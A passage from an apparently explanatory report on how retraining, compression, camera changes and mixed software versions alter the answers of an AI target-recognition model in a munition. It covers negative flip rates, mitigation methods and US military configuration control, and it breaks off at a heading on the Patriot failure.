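Suppose a tester runs the old and new versions of the munition's model on the same 10,000 labelled images. The old model is right on 9,500 and the new one on 9,550, so accuracy has gone from 95.0 to 95.5 per cent. The tester then compares the answers image by image:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,320 | 180 | 9,500 |
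| Old model wrong | 230 | 270 | 500 |
| Total | 9,550 | 450 | 10,000 |

The net gain of 50 consists of 230 repairs and 180 negative flips. Churn is the share of all images on which the two models differ, here (230 + 180)/10,000, or 4.1 per cent. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced a separate measure for the harmful part, the negative flip rate:

NFR = (1/N) × the number of inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

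In the example it is 180/10,000, or 1.8 per cent.

The two accuracy figures would not have revealed this, because the same half-point rise is compatible with very different amounts of churn. If there are x negative flips, the net gain requires x + 50 repairs. The new model makes only 450 errors in all, so x can be anything from 0 to 450. If x is 0, the new model fixes 50 errors and changes nothing else, and churn is 0.5 per cent. If x is 450, it fixes all 500 old errors and makes 450 new ones, and churn is 9.5 per cent.

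When a model has more than two possible outputs, churn can exceed the sum of repairs and negative flips, because the old and new models may give different wrong outputs for the same input.

Papers differ in the total they divide by. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of inputs that the old model got right. For the munition this gives 180/9,500, or 1.9 per cent, which is nearly the same. The choice matters more when the old model was often wrong. In one of their language-model tests, an update broke 365 of 3,000 answers, which is 12.2 per cent of all the answers but 29.3 per cent of the 1,245 that the old model got right.

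Yan and colleagues also compare models of different accuracy using a relative rate, which is the NFR divided by the rate expected if the two models erred independently. That expected rate is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. For the munition it is 0.95 × 0.045, or about 4.3 per cent, so the relative rate is 42 per cent. The new model gets wrong fewer than half as many of the cases the old model got right as a model with the same accuracy and independent errors would.

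All these measures weight errors equally. If 120 of the 180 negative flips are tanks that the munition would now ignore and 60 are civilian lorries that it would now attack, the lorries matter more to anyone deciding whether to release the update. Testers therefore have to count the two kinds of error separately.

Negative flips occur even when the new model is much better. Yan and colleagues found that ResNet-152, which makes far fewer errors than the much older image network AlexNet, still misclassified some images that AlexNet had classified correctly. The negative flip rate was about 3 per cent.

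### Separating the effect of the data from chance

Some of the 4.1 per cent churn may have come from retraining itself rather than from the tyre pictures. When Yan and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-18, twice on the same ImageNet photographs, the error rates were 30.24 and 30.29 per cent, yet the NFR was 6.44 per cent. The developer therefore needs to know how much churn retraining would have caused without the new data.

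One way to find out is to train five models on the old data and five on the revised data, each with its own seed. This gives 10 pairs within each group and 25 pairs across the groups. For a given image, let p be the probability that a run on the old data outputs "military" and q the probability that a run on the revised data does. Two runs on the old data disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two on the revised data with probability 2q(1 − q). One run from each group disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two within-group figures from the across-group figure leaves

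(p − q)².

The revision's contribution to changed answers on an image is (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities that a model gives a particular answer after training on the original and the revised data. This is zero if the revision did not change the probability. When p = q = 0.5, the model's answer changes in half of all retrainings, but not because of the new data. When p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the contribution is 0.64.

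Suppose the average disagreement between runs is 3.8 per cent within the old group, 3.6 per cent within the new group and 4.1 per cent across the two. The within-group average is 3.7 per cent, so the excess is 0.4 points, and about nine tenths of the churn would have happened without the revised data. The remaining tenth may still do harm. On 10,000 images, 0.4 per cent could mean 40 pictures on which every old run gives one answer and every new run gives the other. If all 40 show diggers on lorries, the developer has found a systematic fault that retraining with a new seed will not remove.

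In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on records of census income, credit and mortgage applications. They first trained many models on unchanged data and found that the models did not all agree on 4.7 per cent of the census cases, 5.3 per cent of the credit cases and 2.1 per cent of the mortgage cases. They then compared a model trained on half of the data with one trained on all of it, and the two disagreed on 5.8, 5.0 and 4.2 per cent of cases. When the two training sets differed by only 5 per cent of the records, the models disagreed on 2.8, 2.9 and 0.7 per cent.

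Two models from a group cannot disagree on more cases than the whole group does. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain the mortgage result, where churn after doubling the data was twice the disagreement within the group. For the credit records, chance could explain all of the churn. Even the small revision changed 2.8 per cent of the census answers, which suggests that a developer can't keep churn negligible just by adding very little data.

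Collecting more data does not reliably reduce negative flips either. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, repeatedly selected new images for labelling, added them to the training set and retrained the model. Accuracy rose throughout. From one round to the next, the negative flip rate fell on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but rose on CIFAR-100. Within CIFAR-100, it fell when the researchers used only 5 or 20 of the classes and rose when they used 50 or 100. With 15 classes, it fell when all classes had equal numbers of images and rose when some were scarce in training but common in the test. Their explanation is that a few new images can move the decision boundary a long way when a class starts with few examples.

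The results for scarce classes may be the better guide for this munition, even though having only two outputs seems favourable. The "military" output covers many types of vehicle, and footage from a war is likely to include thousands of ordinary tanks but only a few dozen examples of a new disguise.

Benkert and colleagues also tested how the choice of images affects the results. In an idealised experiment where they already knew the correct labels, they selected only images that the model had classified correctly before the latest retraining and wrongly after it. This gave some of the highest accuracy, and fewer negative flips than selecting images that both versions got wrong. Selecting images that both versions got right produced the fewest flips, but the new model learned little from them. A developer could apply this by having people first label the vehicles on which the last two versions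 disagree.

### Training onward from the old weights

The developer can load the old model's weights and continue training instead of starting from random weights. This saves time and keeps the new model closer to the old one, but the result depends heavily on whether the old images are still in the training data.

Suppose the developer continues the toy model's training on disguised tanks alone. Every image is now military, so raising the weight for tyres always reduces the error, and the weight keeps rising past −0.2. Once it reaches 0.1, an ordinary six-wheeled lorry scores 0.6 and the model classifies it as military. The model has lost its ability to recognise lorries because none of the recent training images contained one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The standard precaution is to train on the old and new images together, which is only possible if the developer has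 kept the old ones.

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, took this precaution with a language model that sorts short texts. They trained on the combined data in two ways, starting either from the old model's weights or from the general-purpose model on which the old model was based. Starting from the old weights lowered the NFR from 3.3 to 2.8 per cent on requests to a voice assistant, from 3.0 to 1.6 on banking enquiries and from 3.4 to 2.4 on news articles. Accuracy was about the same either way.

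Yan and colleagues found that starting from the old weights does not remove all negative flips in image models either. In experiments by Adam and colleagues, continuing from the old weights reduced the negative flip rate (NFR) on CIFAR-10 from 6.4 to 5.4 per cent, but on several of their 13 datasets the new model was less accurate than one trained from scratch.

### Methods that reduce negative flips

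Yan and colleagues train the new model to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. The training run minimises the sum of the usual error and a penalty,

Σ [a + b × 1(old model right)] × D(new, old),

where D is half the squared distance between the two models' scores for an image. The term 1(old model right) is 1 if the old model classified that image correctly and 0 if not. With a = 1 and b = 5, the new model pays six times as much for departing from a correct old answer as for departing from a wrong one. Yan and colleagues call the method focal distillation, after distillation, the general practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

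The table compares it with plain retraining on ImageNet. All figures are percentages. The experiments with revised data used a larger network than the experiment with unchanged data, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Change to the training data | NFR, plain | NFR, imitation | Error, plain | Error, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.44 | 2.35 | 30.29 | 30.47 |
| Twice as many images per class | 3.98 | 2.85 | 23.65 | 24.77 |
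| Twice as many classes | 8.05 | 7.37 | 23.65 | 25.11 |

The method removed nearly two thirds of the negative flips when the training data was unchanged. With twice as many images, it removed just over a quarter and reduced the 4.9-point accuracy gain from the extra images by 1.1 points. With twice as many classes, it removed less than a tenth and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. It therefore works less well for updates that add images or classes, which are the ones a weapons developer has most reason to make.

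A model trained to stay close to its predecessor learns less from new data because the old model's outputs can contradict the new labels. Adam and colleagues describe a simpler form of distillation in which the target for each image is a weighted average of the label and the old model's output. Suppose the old model gives a disguised tank a 0.1 probability of being military, and the label is 1. If the old model's output has a weight of 50 per cent, the target is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If its weight is 70 per cent, the target is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. With a threshold of 0.5, a model that matched the second target exactly would still fail to classify the tank as military, which the update was meant to correct.

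Yan and colleagues conclude that the new model has to see the old one's behaviour on all images to reproduce it well, which means imitating some of its mistakes. When they set a to 0 and b to 1, so that the new model imitated the old one only where it was right, the NFR fell only from 6.44 to 5.25 per cent, and the error rate rose to 31.52 per cent. An exact copy of the old model would have an NFR of zero but would have learned nothing about tyres.

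Schumann and colleagues leave training alone and average the weights afterwards:

w = t × w_old + (1 − t) × w_new,

with t between 0 and 1. This depends on having trained the new model from the old weights, so that both lie in the same valley of the error surface. When the researchers instead started from the general-purpose model, the result was three times as far from the old weights, and a ridge of high error lay in between.

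When the new data only added examples of existing classes, averaging reduced the NFR to 1.4 per cent for the voice assistant, 0.8 per cent for banking and 1.5 per cent for news, compared with 3.0 to 3.4 per cent for fresh models. Accuracy was 0.7 points lower on banking and unchanged on the other two collections. When the new data also introduced new classes, averaging helped on the voice assistant and banking collections but not on news, where the NFR was 3.6 per cent, against 3.5 per cent for a fresh model. The old weights contain no information about a new class, so giving them too much influence quickly destroys the model's ability to recognise it.

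The munition would still run only one model, and the developer can try many values of t without retraining. But these experiments used text and at most 1,500 training examples, so they don't show that the method works for target recognition.

Ricci and colleagues designed their method for updates that add classes. During training they add a constant k to the score of every new class, and they remove it when the model goes into use. The model therefore has to learn higher scores for the old classes to classify their images correctly, which preserves their margins. Used alone on ImageNet, the constant lowered the NFR from 9.2 to 7.7 per cent but raised the error rate over all classes from 32.9 to 34.1 per cent, because the model learned the new classes less well. The full method therefore also trains the model to imitate both the old model and a fresh one trained on all the classes. This lowered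 the NFR to 6.1 per cent, with an overall error rate of 32.8 per cent. It requires training one more model and tuning k for each collection.

A bias towards the old classes can be dangerous. If the new class is "ambulance" and the old ones include "armoured carrier", the munition could attack more ambulances. The full method uses a fresh model to limit this bias, but an average error rate would not show whether it had worked for ambulances.

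Adam and colleagues avoid the conflict by keeping both models. Their system uses the old model's answer unless the new model's confidence is higher, both at the end of training and on average during it. On CIFAR-10 the NFR was 2.0 per cent, compared with 4.4 for distillation and 6.4 for plain retraining, with little loss of accuracy. However, the munition would have to run two models on every image. The experiments also drew the old and new data from the same source, unlike in the tyre example. If the old model classifies a disguised tank as civilian with high confidence, the system may keep that answer.

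### Predicting which answers will flip

With a list of the answers most likely to change, testers would know where to look before an update arrives. To build one using the method of Watson-Daniels and colleagues, the developer trains many models on today's data with different random seeds, keeps those with nearly the lowest error, and marks every test case on which any two of them disagree. The idea is that a case whose answer depends on the seed will probably also be sensitive to new data.

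For standard networks and a 5 per cent data revision, the list of marked cases included 73 per cent of those that later changed for census income, 85 per cent for credit and 78 per cent for mortgages. The census list did far better than a random selection, since it covered only 4.7 per cent of all cases. After the training data doubled, the list included only between 47 and 68 per cent of the cases that changed, because models trained on the current data can't show what a model will learn from new data. They might all classify a tank covered in tyres as civilian, for example, and the list would then omit it.

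The method also doesn't predict whether a change will be a repair or a negative flip, and it doesn't help a developer choose a model that will be easier to update. Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that two models from the same random training procedure have the same expected churn against any given successor. A developer can use the set to find fragile cases, but trying more seeds won't, on average, produce a more stable starting point.

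Using the model's uncertainty takes less work. Yan and colleagues found that images which became negative flips tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many that did not flip. Sheng and Lu tested this more broadly on language models. They studied six updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using models with 7 to 9 billion weights and two tests each of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Five were ordinary successions, and the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was a much larger jump that they treated separately.

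For each of the five ordinary updates, they took the questions the old model had answered correctly and tried to predict which ones the new model would get wrong. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen question the new model got wrong as riskier than a randomly chosen one it still got right. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, but only 0.57 to 0.68 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 0.42 to 0.80.

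Signals that compare the two versions sometimes helped. One measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old. Adding it to confidence raised the score on MATH by 0.079 for the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but lowered it by 0.007 for the update from Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5. On HumanEval, it raised the score by 0.215 for Gemma and lowered it by 0.112 for Mistral, but these figures are imprecise because they are based on only 17 and 10 broken answers. The larger tests still support the main finding that no signal was best for every task and update.

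Predicting which answers an update will break is even harder in service, where nobody knows which answers the old model would have got right. When Sheng and Lu applied the signals to all the questions, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. In the update from Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5, using confidence to choose those questions recovered 40 per cent of the broken answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For Gemma on HumanEval, confidence recovered none, while a signal that compared the two versions recovered 29 per cent and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Sheng and Lu picked that signal after seeing the results, whereas a developer would have to choose one before releasing the update. Sending questions back to the old model would also lose some of the new model's corrections.

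## Changes in behaviour between the trained model and the weapon in service

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on the large computers that trained it. A munition runs a compressed copy of the model on a small chip, with images from its own camera, so the copy may classify some vehicles differently even though nobody has retrained the model.

### Compression to fewer bits

Training normally stores each weight as a 32-bit number. To save memory and time, engineers often convert the weights and the intermediate results of the arithmetic to 8-bit integers, a step called quantization. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so the converter picks a step size s and replaces each number x with the nearest multiple of s:

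x̂ = s × round(x/s).

The rounding error is at most s/2 if x lies within the range that the 256 values cover. A wider range needs a larger s, so one very large number makes the rounding coarser for every other number that uses the same s. Engineers usually estimate the range of the intermediate results by running a sample of images, called calibration images, through the model.

Using one rounding step for a whole group of numbers can disable a model completely. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a model that finds cucumbers in camera images and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Compressing the model cut the time per image from 1,929 to 793 milliseconds, but it no longer found any cucumbers. The model's last stage puts the coordinates of each object, which run from 0 to 640, in the same group as its confidence, which runs from 0 to 1. The coordinates forced a step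 of 7.71, so a confidence of 0.85 rounded to zero and fell below the detection threshold. Better calibration could not have helped, because even if the 256 available values covered only the range from 0 to 640, they would be 2.5 apart and a confidence of 1 would still round to zero. Keeping the last stage at 32 bits restored the detections but raised the time per image to 1,406 milliseconds.

A munition with this fault would ignore every vehicle, and almost any test would reveal it. Smaller losses are harder to notice. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) compares 32-bit and 8-bit versions of four image models. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 73.0 to 66.5 per cent, while a variant called Wide ResNet-50 lost only 1 to 2 per cent. But the variant had the largest drop of the four, 8 per cent, on a measure of how reliably a model ranks positive examples above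 negative ones. Accuracy depends on a single threshold, so it may not reflect damage to the ranking that would appear if someone later moved the threshold.

Compression can also leave a model almost unchanged. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports 964,920 comparisons of an image model's scores before and after 8-bit conversion, with some operations left at 32 bits. The largest change in an image's scores was typically about 0.0002 and never more than 0.159. If no score changes by more than e, the gap between two scores changes by at most 2e, so the model's answer can change only if the gap was 2e or less. All the changed answers in the study were within this limit. The munition compares one score with a fixed threshold, so its answer can change only if that score was within e of the threshold.

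Compression has a less predictable effect on a model's accuracy with poor images. *CrowdCC* (2026) measures how much the errors of crowd-counting models grow when the images are degraded. Across 104 comparisons, converting to 16 bits typically changed this growth by 0.04 percentage points and converting to 8 bits by 1.91. The 8-bit version was less sensitive to degraded images in 60 comparisons and more sensitive in 44. The munition's developer therefore could not tell from a test in clear weather whether compression had made the munition better or worse in fog.

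### Conversion for another chip or software library

The tools that convert a model for a particular chip or software library differ in how they choose step sizes and in which operations they leave at higher precision. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) counts the inputs on which a model's answer changes after 8-bit conversion by different tools. When conversion preserved accuracy, the changes were concentrated among inputs with a small margin. But on two of the models, some conversions changed the answers for a large share of all inputs, and the margin then did little to predict which ones. A developer who rechecked only borderline vehicles could therefore miss most of the answers changed by a bad conversion.

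In the same experiments, returning all the compressed operations in four image models to full precision repaired 95.7 to 99.5 per cent of the flips, so the loss of precision caused nearly all of them. No single type of operation accounted for more than 61 per cent of the flips on any model. Exempting one operation from compression, as in the cucumber model, therefore may not be enough.

The processor may matter less. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, ran one image model on five phones with different processors and gave each phone the same image files. The results differed between phones on only 0.64 per cent of images. The researchers traced the differences to how two of the phones decoded JPEG files, and the differences vanished with another file format. Five phones are a small sample, but the result suggests checking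 the converter and the image-loading software before the processor.

Military developers already do this kind of conversion. The Defense Innovation Unit's catalogue entry *Latent AI — AMMO* describes software from Project AMMO, the Navy's effort to retrain models for underwater drones. The software compresses models and compiles them for several types of processor, with what the entry calls "minimal accuracy loss". As with retraining, many individual answers can change even when average accuracy falls only slightly.

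### A new camera or image-processing step

A camera corrects colours, removes noise and often compresses the picture before the model receives it. If a supplier replaces the camera or revises its internal software, the model receives slightly different pixel values for the same tank.

For their main experiment, Cidon and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room and used each to photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. They ran all the photographs through one model with fixed weights. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59 and 64 per cent. But for 14 to 17 per cent of the pictures, the model was right about at least one phone's photograph and wrong about at least one other's.

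The researchers then took raw images from two of the phones and varied one processing step at a time. The table shows the model's accuracy and the share of images it classified correctly in some versions but not others.

| Step varied | Accuracy, per cent | Right in some versions, wrong in others, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (three settings) | 54.0 to 54.5 | 7.6 |
| File format (four formats) | 53.9 to 55.2 | 9.66 |
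| Software that turns raw data into a picture (two programs) | 49.96 and 54.75 | 14.11 |

The last row is the most striking because it compares only two versions, and comparing more versions gives more chances for disagreement. The two were Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick, programs that stood in for the processing chips inside cameras. Two successive versions of one military camera might differ less. Results can also disagree when the equipment stays the same. Two photographs of a water bottle, taken a second apart by a phone that nobody had touched, were labelled differently, one as "bubble" and the other as "water bottle".

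To reduce the disagreement, Cidon and colleagues trained the model further on matching photographs from two phones and penalised it for treating the two versions differently. After ordinary further training on one phone's photographs, 7.22 per cent of the test pictures still gave inconsistent results. The penalty lowered this to 3.91 per cent, or to 4.22 per cent with only ten photographs per class from the second phone. The munition's developer could do the same with a few images from a new camera, but this changes the weights, so it has the side effects of retraining.

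### A moved threshold

When the developer lowers the munition's threshold, answers can change only from "not military" to "military". When the developer raises it, they can change only from "military" to "not military". Testers who have saved the model's scores can identify every changed answer without running the model again.

The effect of lowering the classification threshold depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the search area. Suppose the munition searches an area with 10 tanks and 990 civilian vehicles. With a threshold of 0.8, it classifies 8 tanks and 5 civilian vehicles as military. With a threshold of 0.6, it classifies 9 tanks and 30 civilian vehicles as military. The share of vehicles classified as military that are tanks falls from 62 to 23 per cent. On a test set with equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles, the same change would raise accuracy from about 90 to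 93 per cent.

The same threshold can have a different effect when the model changes. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, compared two versions of Microsoft's face recognition software on portraits from the American Civil War. With the threshold at 0.50, the 2017 version returned an average of 378 possible matches per search and the 2021 version returned 20. The newer model found more of the correct matches, even though it gave far fewer faces a score above 0.50. A weapons developer who installs a new model therefore has to choose the threshold again, even if the old number still looks reasonable.

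### A change in another model that feeds this one

Many recognition systems use several models in sequence. In a more elaborate munition, a detector might find vehicles in the camera image and crop a small picture of each, which the classifier then sorts into "military" or "not military". A new detector that cropped more loosely would give the classifier pictures with more background and a smaller vehicle.

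Improving the detector can increase the number of vehicles that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the old detector finds 800 of 1,000 vehicles, and the classifier gets 16 of those 800 wrong, or 2 per cent. A new detector finds the same 800 and another 150 that are small and far away. If the classifier rarely saw such vehicles in training, it might get 20 per cent of them wrong, which adds 30 errors. The total rises from 16 to 46, although the classifier has not changed. Testing the detector alone would show only that it finds more vehicles.

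The system for measuring cucumber length is an extreme example. Compression stopped its detector from finding any cucumbers, so the later steps had nothing to measure.

### Operators who know the old model's errors

People who use a model for long enough learn which mistakes it makes. If a person approves each target, that knowledge affects which recommendations they accept. If a munition selects its own targets, it affects where the crew launches. A crew that has seen the old version mistake irrigation equipment for rocket launchers may avoid farmland with such equipment. If the new version recognises irrigation equipment but mistakes grain trailers for launchers, the crew's precaution no longer protects the farmers.

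Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this effect with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system that was right 80 per cent of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Accepting all the advice would also earn nothing on average, so workers made money only by learning when the system erred, which might be on every blue square, for example.

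Each worker judged 150 objects. Halfway through, the researchers updated the system to raise its accuracy to 85 per cent, but the update differed between groups. In one group, the errors followed the same pattern as before. In another, the update only removed errors, so the system might now fail on small blue squares but not on large ones. In a third, it introduced errors on objects that the system had previously judged correctly. Workers in the third group did worse than workers whose system received no update. Those whose update only removed errors did better.

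The payments show why a more accurate system can reduce a worker's earnings. A worker who knows exactly when the 80 per cent system errs earns an average of 0.80 × 4, or 3.2 cents, per object. Suppose the update fixes half of the old errors but adds new ones on 5 per cent of objects, raising accuracy to 85 per cent. If the worker keeps following the old rule, average earnings fall to 0.75 × 4 − 0.05 × 16, or 2.2 cents. The new errors all occur where the worker has learned to trust the system, and each one loses as much as four correct answers earn.

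Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining avoids such errors. Their compatibility score, C, is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, so any negative flip brings it below 1. They trained two types of model to predict repeat offending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Performance improved in all six cases, but C was only 0.40 to 0.76. An update to a mature model would probably preserve more of the old model's correct answers, because a first version trained on 200 examples is very rough.

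The game does not show how trained soldiers would respond. Its workers could not draw on expertise because the researchers had assigned the correct answers at random, whereas a gunner can often recognise a tank without help. The workers also learned after every object whether their decision had been right. Soldiers may wait a long time for such feedback, which would make the new errors harder to learn.

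Mohanty and colleagues instead tested whether people notice an unannounced update. Each of 252 participants carried out eight searches of the Civil War portraits. The software picked the old or the new model at random for each search, and participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.87 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. The screen showed the number of matches, which differed greatly between the two models, but this did not significantly help them. Participants had only eight searches to learn how the models behaved, so the result is weak evidence about experienced operators.

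Announcing an update helps only if the notice is specific. "Version 12 is more accurate" would have been true for Bansal and colleagues' third group, but the workers would not have learned from it which advice to stop trusting. For the munition, a useful notice would list the kinds of vehicle whose classification has changed. It might also have to cover changes to what operators see on their screens. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, ran randomised experiments on updates that change a model's explanations for its answers. Mohanty and colleagues note that such changes can affect trust even when the answers stay the same.

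### Fleets with mixed versions

An update rarely reaches every weapon at once. Some munitions may be in a ship's magazine or in sealed containers, and others may have an older chip that cannot run the new model. Updates were also slow until recently for the Navy's Lionfish underwater drone, whose operators removed the software, mailed it to engineers and got it back six months later (Taylor, 2024, *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*).

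Mixing versions changes what a group of munitions does, even if the versions are equally accurate. Suppose the old version misjudges 30 of 1,000 civilian lorries and the new version also misjudges 30, of which 20 are the same. If each munition examines every lorry, a group running one version puts 30 lorries at risk and a mixed group puts 40 at risk, because a lorry is in danger when either version misjudges it. Likewise, a disguised tank escapes a mixed group only if both versions miss it. A mixed group therefore finds more targets and endangers more civilians than a test of either version alone would suggest.

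When munitions in service carry different software versions, an enemy can't be sure of hiding from all of them, because a disguise that defeats the old version may fail against the new one. But the crew can no longer expect every munition to behave the same way, and after a mistaken attack investigators may blame the wrong version unless records show which one the munition carried.

Weapons with the same version number can also behave differently if their parts differ. Cidon and colleagues cite reports that phones sold as the same model may contain different image-processing chips. A munitions factory that changes its camera supplier halfway through a production run could similarly produce weapons with different parts but the same version number, without an update.

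An armed force sometimes has good reason to use different versions of a model. Latent AI, a supplier to Project AMMO, quotes a Navy official saying that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii. A model retrained for one may work poorly on the other, so a drone that moves between them may need a different version for each.

### How fast armed forces update models

Project AMMO is the best-documented case of fast military retraining. A demonstration in autumn 2023 cut the time for updates from six months to a few days, and ExecutiveBiz reported in 2024 that the five companies involved would move into production. Domino's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* now gives 6 days for retraining, down from 12 months, and 6 days for installation on the drones, down from 6 months. Domino is one of the five suppliers and has an interest in impressive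 figures, but its installation time agrees with the 97 per cent reduction that Defense Daily reported, since 3 per cent of six months is between five and six days.

The US government wants this pace adopted more widely. In January 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, published an AI strategy that tells officials to arrange for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). That deadline covers the large general-purpose models that AI companies sell, rather than a small recognition model in a munition. Other parts of the strategy apply more broadly, including calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt" and for the removal of "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification. A new board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy also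 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

When a munition fails to recognise tanks disguised with tyres, updating it quickly has military value, because the disguise keeps working until the munition is updated. But if the developer releases a new version every week, operators have little time to learn one version's errors before the next arrives. Weapons that miss a few updates may also fall several versions behind, so a fleet could contain many versions rather than two.

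The rules in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September 2026, are meant to fit checks into this faster cycle. They apply to nearly all of the department's software, including software embedded in equipment, once it has left early research and prototyping. *Accelerated Mission Software* describes software as "never done" and treats testing as continuous rather than as a final step, but it keeps operational testing. It also requires each part of the department to set performance benchmarks for AI, check them before deployment and monitor them during use. Software must have a means of recovery, such as rollback to an earlier version. A rollback that reaches only some weapons also leaves a mixed fleet.

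How much these checks catch will depend on the benchmarks. Average accuracy alone would have given almost no sign of the inconsistent answers in Cidon and colleagues' JPEG test. Monitoring in use is also harder for a munition than for an underwater drone, which comes back with images that sailors can compare with what the model reported. A munition destroys its camera on impact, so unless it has transmitted its images, the developer may never learn whether the vehicle it hit was a tank.

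## Identifying and recording a version

After a munition hits the wrong vehicle, investigators need to know which software it carried and who approved that software. Armed forces use configuration control to record both. This works well for hardware and hand-written code, because engineers can usually work out what a change affects. They can't do this with retrained weights, so the records for a model have to contain more than those for an ordinary program.

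### Baselines, boards and audits

The US military bases its configuration management on standards from SAE, an engineering standards body. The current edition of the main standard, *Configuration Management Standard* (EIA-649C, 2019), defines five functions, which the Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2021) lists as planning, identification, change management, status accounting, and verification and audit. SAE's *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (EIA-649-1A, 2020) contains requirements that a buyer can adapt and write into a contract. The Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (MIL-HDBK-61B, 2020), most recently listed as 61B(1), only gives advice and cannot be cited as a requirement.

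The programme office first divides the weapon into configuration items. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Configuration Change Management* (2024) defines a configuration item as hardware, software or a combination of both that serves an end use and the programme manages separately. A munition's camera, chip and navigation software could each be one, and the machine-learning model should be one too. If all the software forms a single item, a retrained model appears in the records only as a new software build, and a reader can't tell whether the weights changed.

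A baseline is an approved description of the weapon at one point in time, and engineers define every later change against it. The functional baseline describes what the weapon must do, such as recognising a tank at a given distance. The allocated baseline divides those requirements among the configuration items. The product baseline describes the design in enough detail to build it, including specifications for the code. A model fits this scheme badly because nobody writes a specification for individual weights. The programme office has to put the finished weights in the product baseline, along with the procedure that produced them.

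Under the Air Force process, a change begins as a request. If the programme office accepts it, the developer or the office prepares a formal proposal, and specialists assess its effect on cybersecurity and airworthiness. A configuration control board then advises its chair, who approves, rejects or defers the change. The chair is usually the programme manager, and the members come from fields such as engineering, testing and logistics. An approved change is monitored until there is evidence that it is in place.

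The Air Force centre aims to decide within 90 days of receiving the formal proposal, far longer than the Navy reportedly needs to retrain and install a model for its underwater drones. Under the Department of War's 2026 software rules, officials are to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. This should shorten the wait, but fewer specialists may see a change before it is released.

The Air Force process also sorts proposals into major changes, which affect function, performance or interchangeability, and minor changes, which have little or no significant effect on these. Nobody knows which label fits a retrained model until someone has compared its outputs with the old model's. The label matters because the guidebook gives the government control of major changes after the critical design review, a formal check of the detailed design. If the contractor labels a retrained model as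 a minor change, the government may not scrutinise it. A safer rule would be to treat every retrained model as a major change until a comparison shows otherwise.

A programme sometimes accepts weapons that don't match the baseline under a variance, which covers a stated number of units or a stated period and leaves the baseline unchanged. If a factory switches cameras partway through a production run, as in the earlier example, a variance records which munitions are affected.

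Status accounting is the running record of which changes the board has approved and which weapons have received them. Audits compare the records with the weapons. A functional audit checks performance against the requirements, and a physical audit checks the finished product against the product baseline. For munitions already in storage, an auditor could open a sample of containers, read the software version from each weapon and compare it with the status record.

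### Tracing a change in code and in weights

If a programmer edits the function that converts a munition's altitude from feet to metres, software tools can list every function that calls it or uses its result. Engineers then review and retest those functions first. The list may miss some affected functions, because functions can also affect each other through shared memory or by taking longer to run.

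Retraining leaves no such list. A comparison of the old and new weight files shows that nearly every number has changed. If the changes are small, the effect on the score s for an image x is approximately

Δs(x) ≈ Σ (∂s(x)/∂w_i) × Δw_i,

where Δw_i is the change in weight i, ∂s(x)/∂w_i is the sensitivity of the score to that weight, and the sum covers all the weights. An engineer can calculate this for any image on file, but running both models on the image takes less work and gives the exact answer. The formula can't tell the engineer which kinds of vehicle to photograph. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that such "black box" components have unknown performance in scenarios that nobody has tested.

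How much two weight files differ is a poor guide to how differently the models behave. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer, together with all their connections, many numbers in the file change position but the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding. But changing a single number in the last layer could raise the score the model gives every vehicle.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

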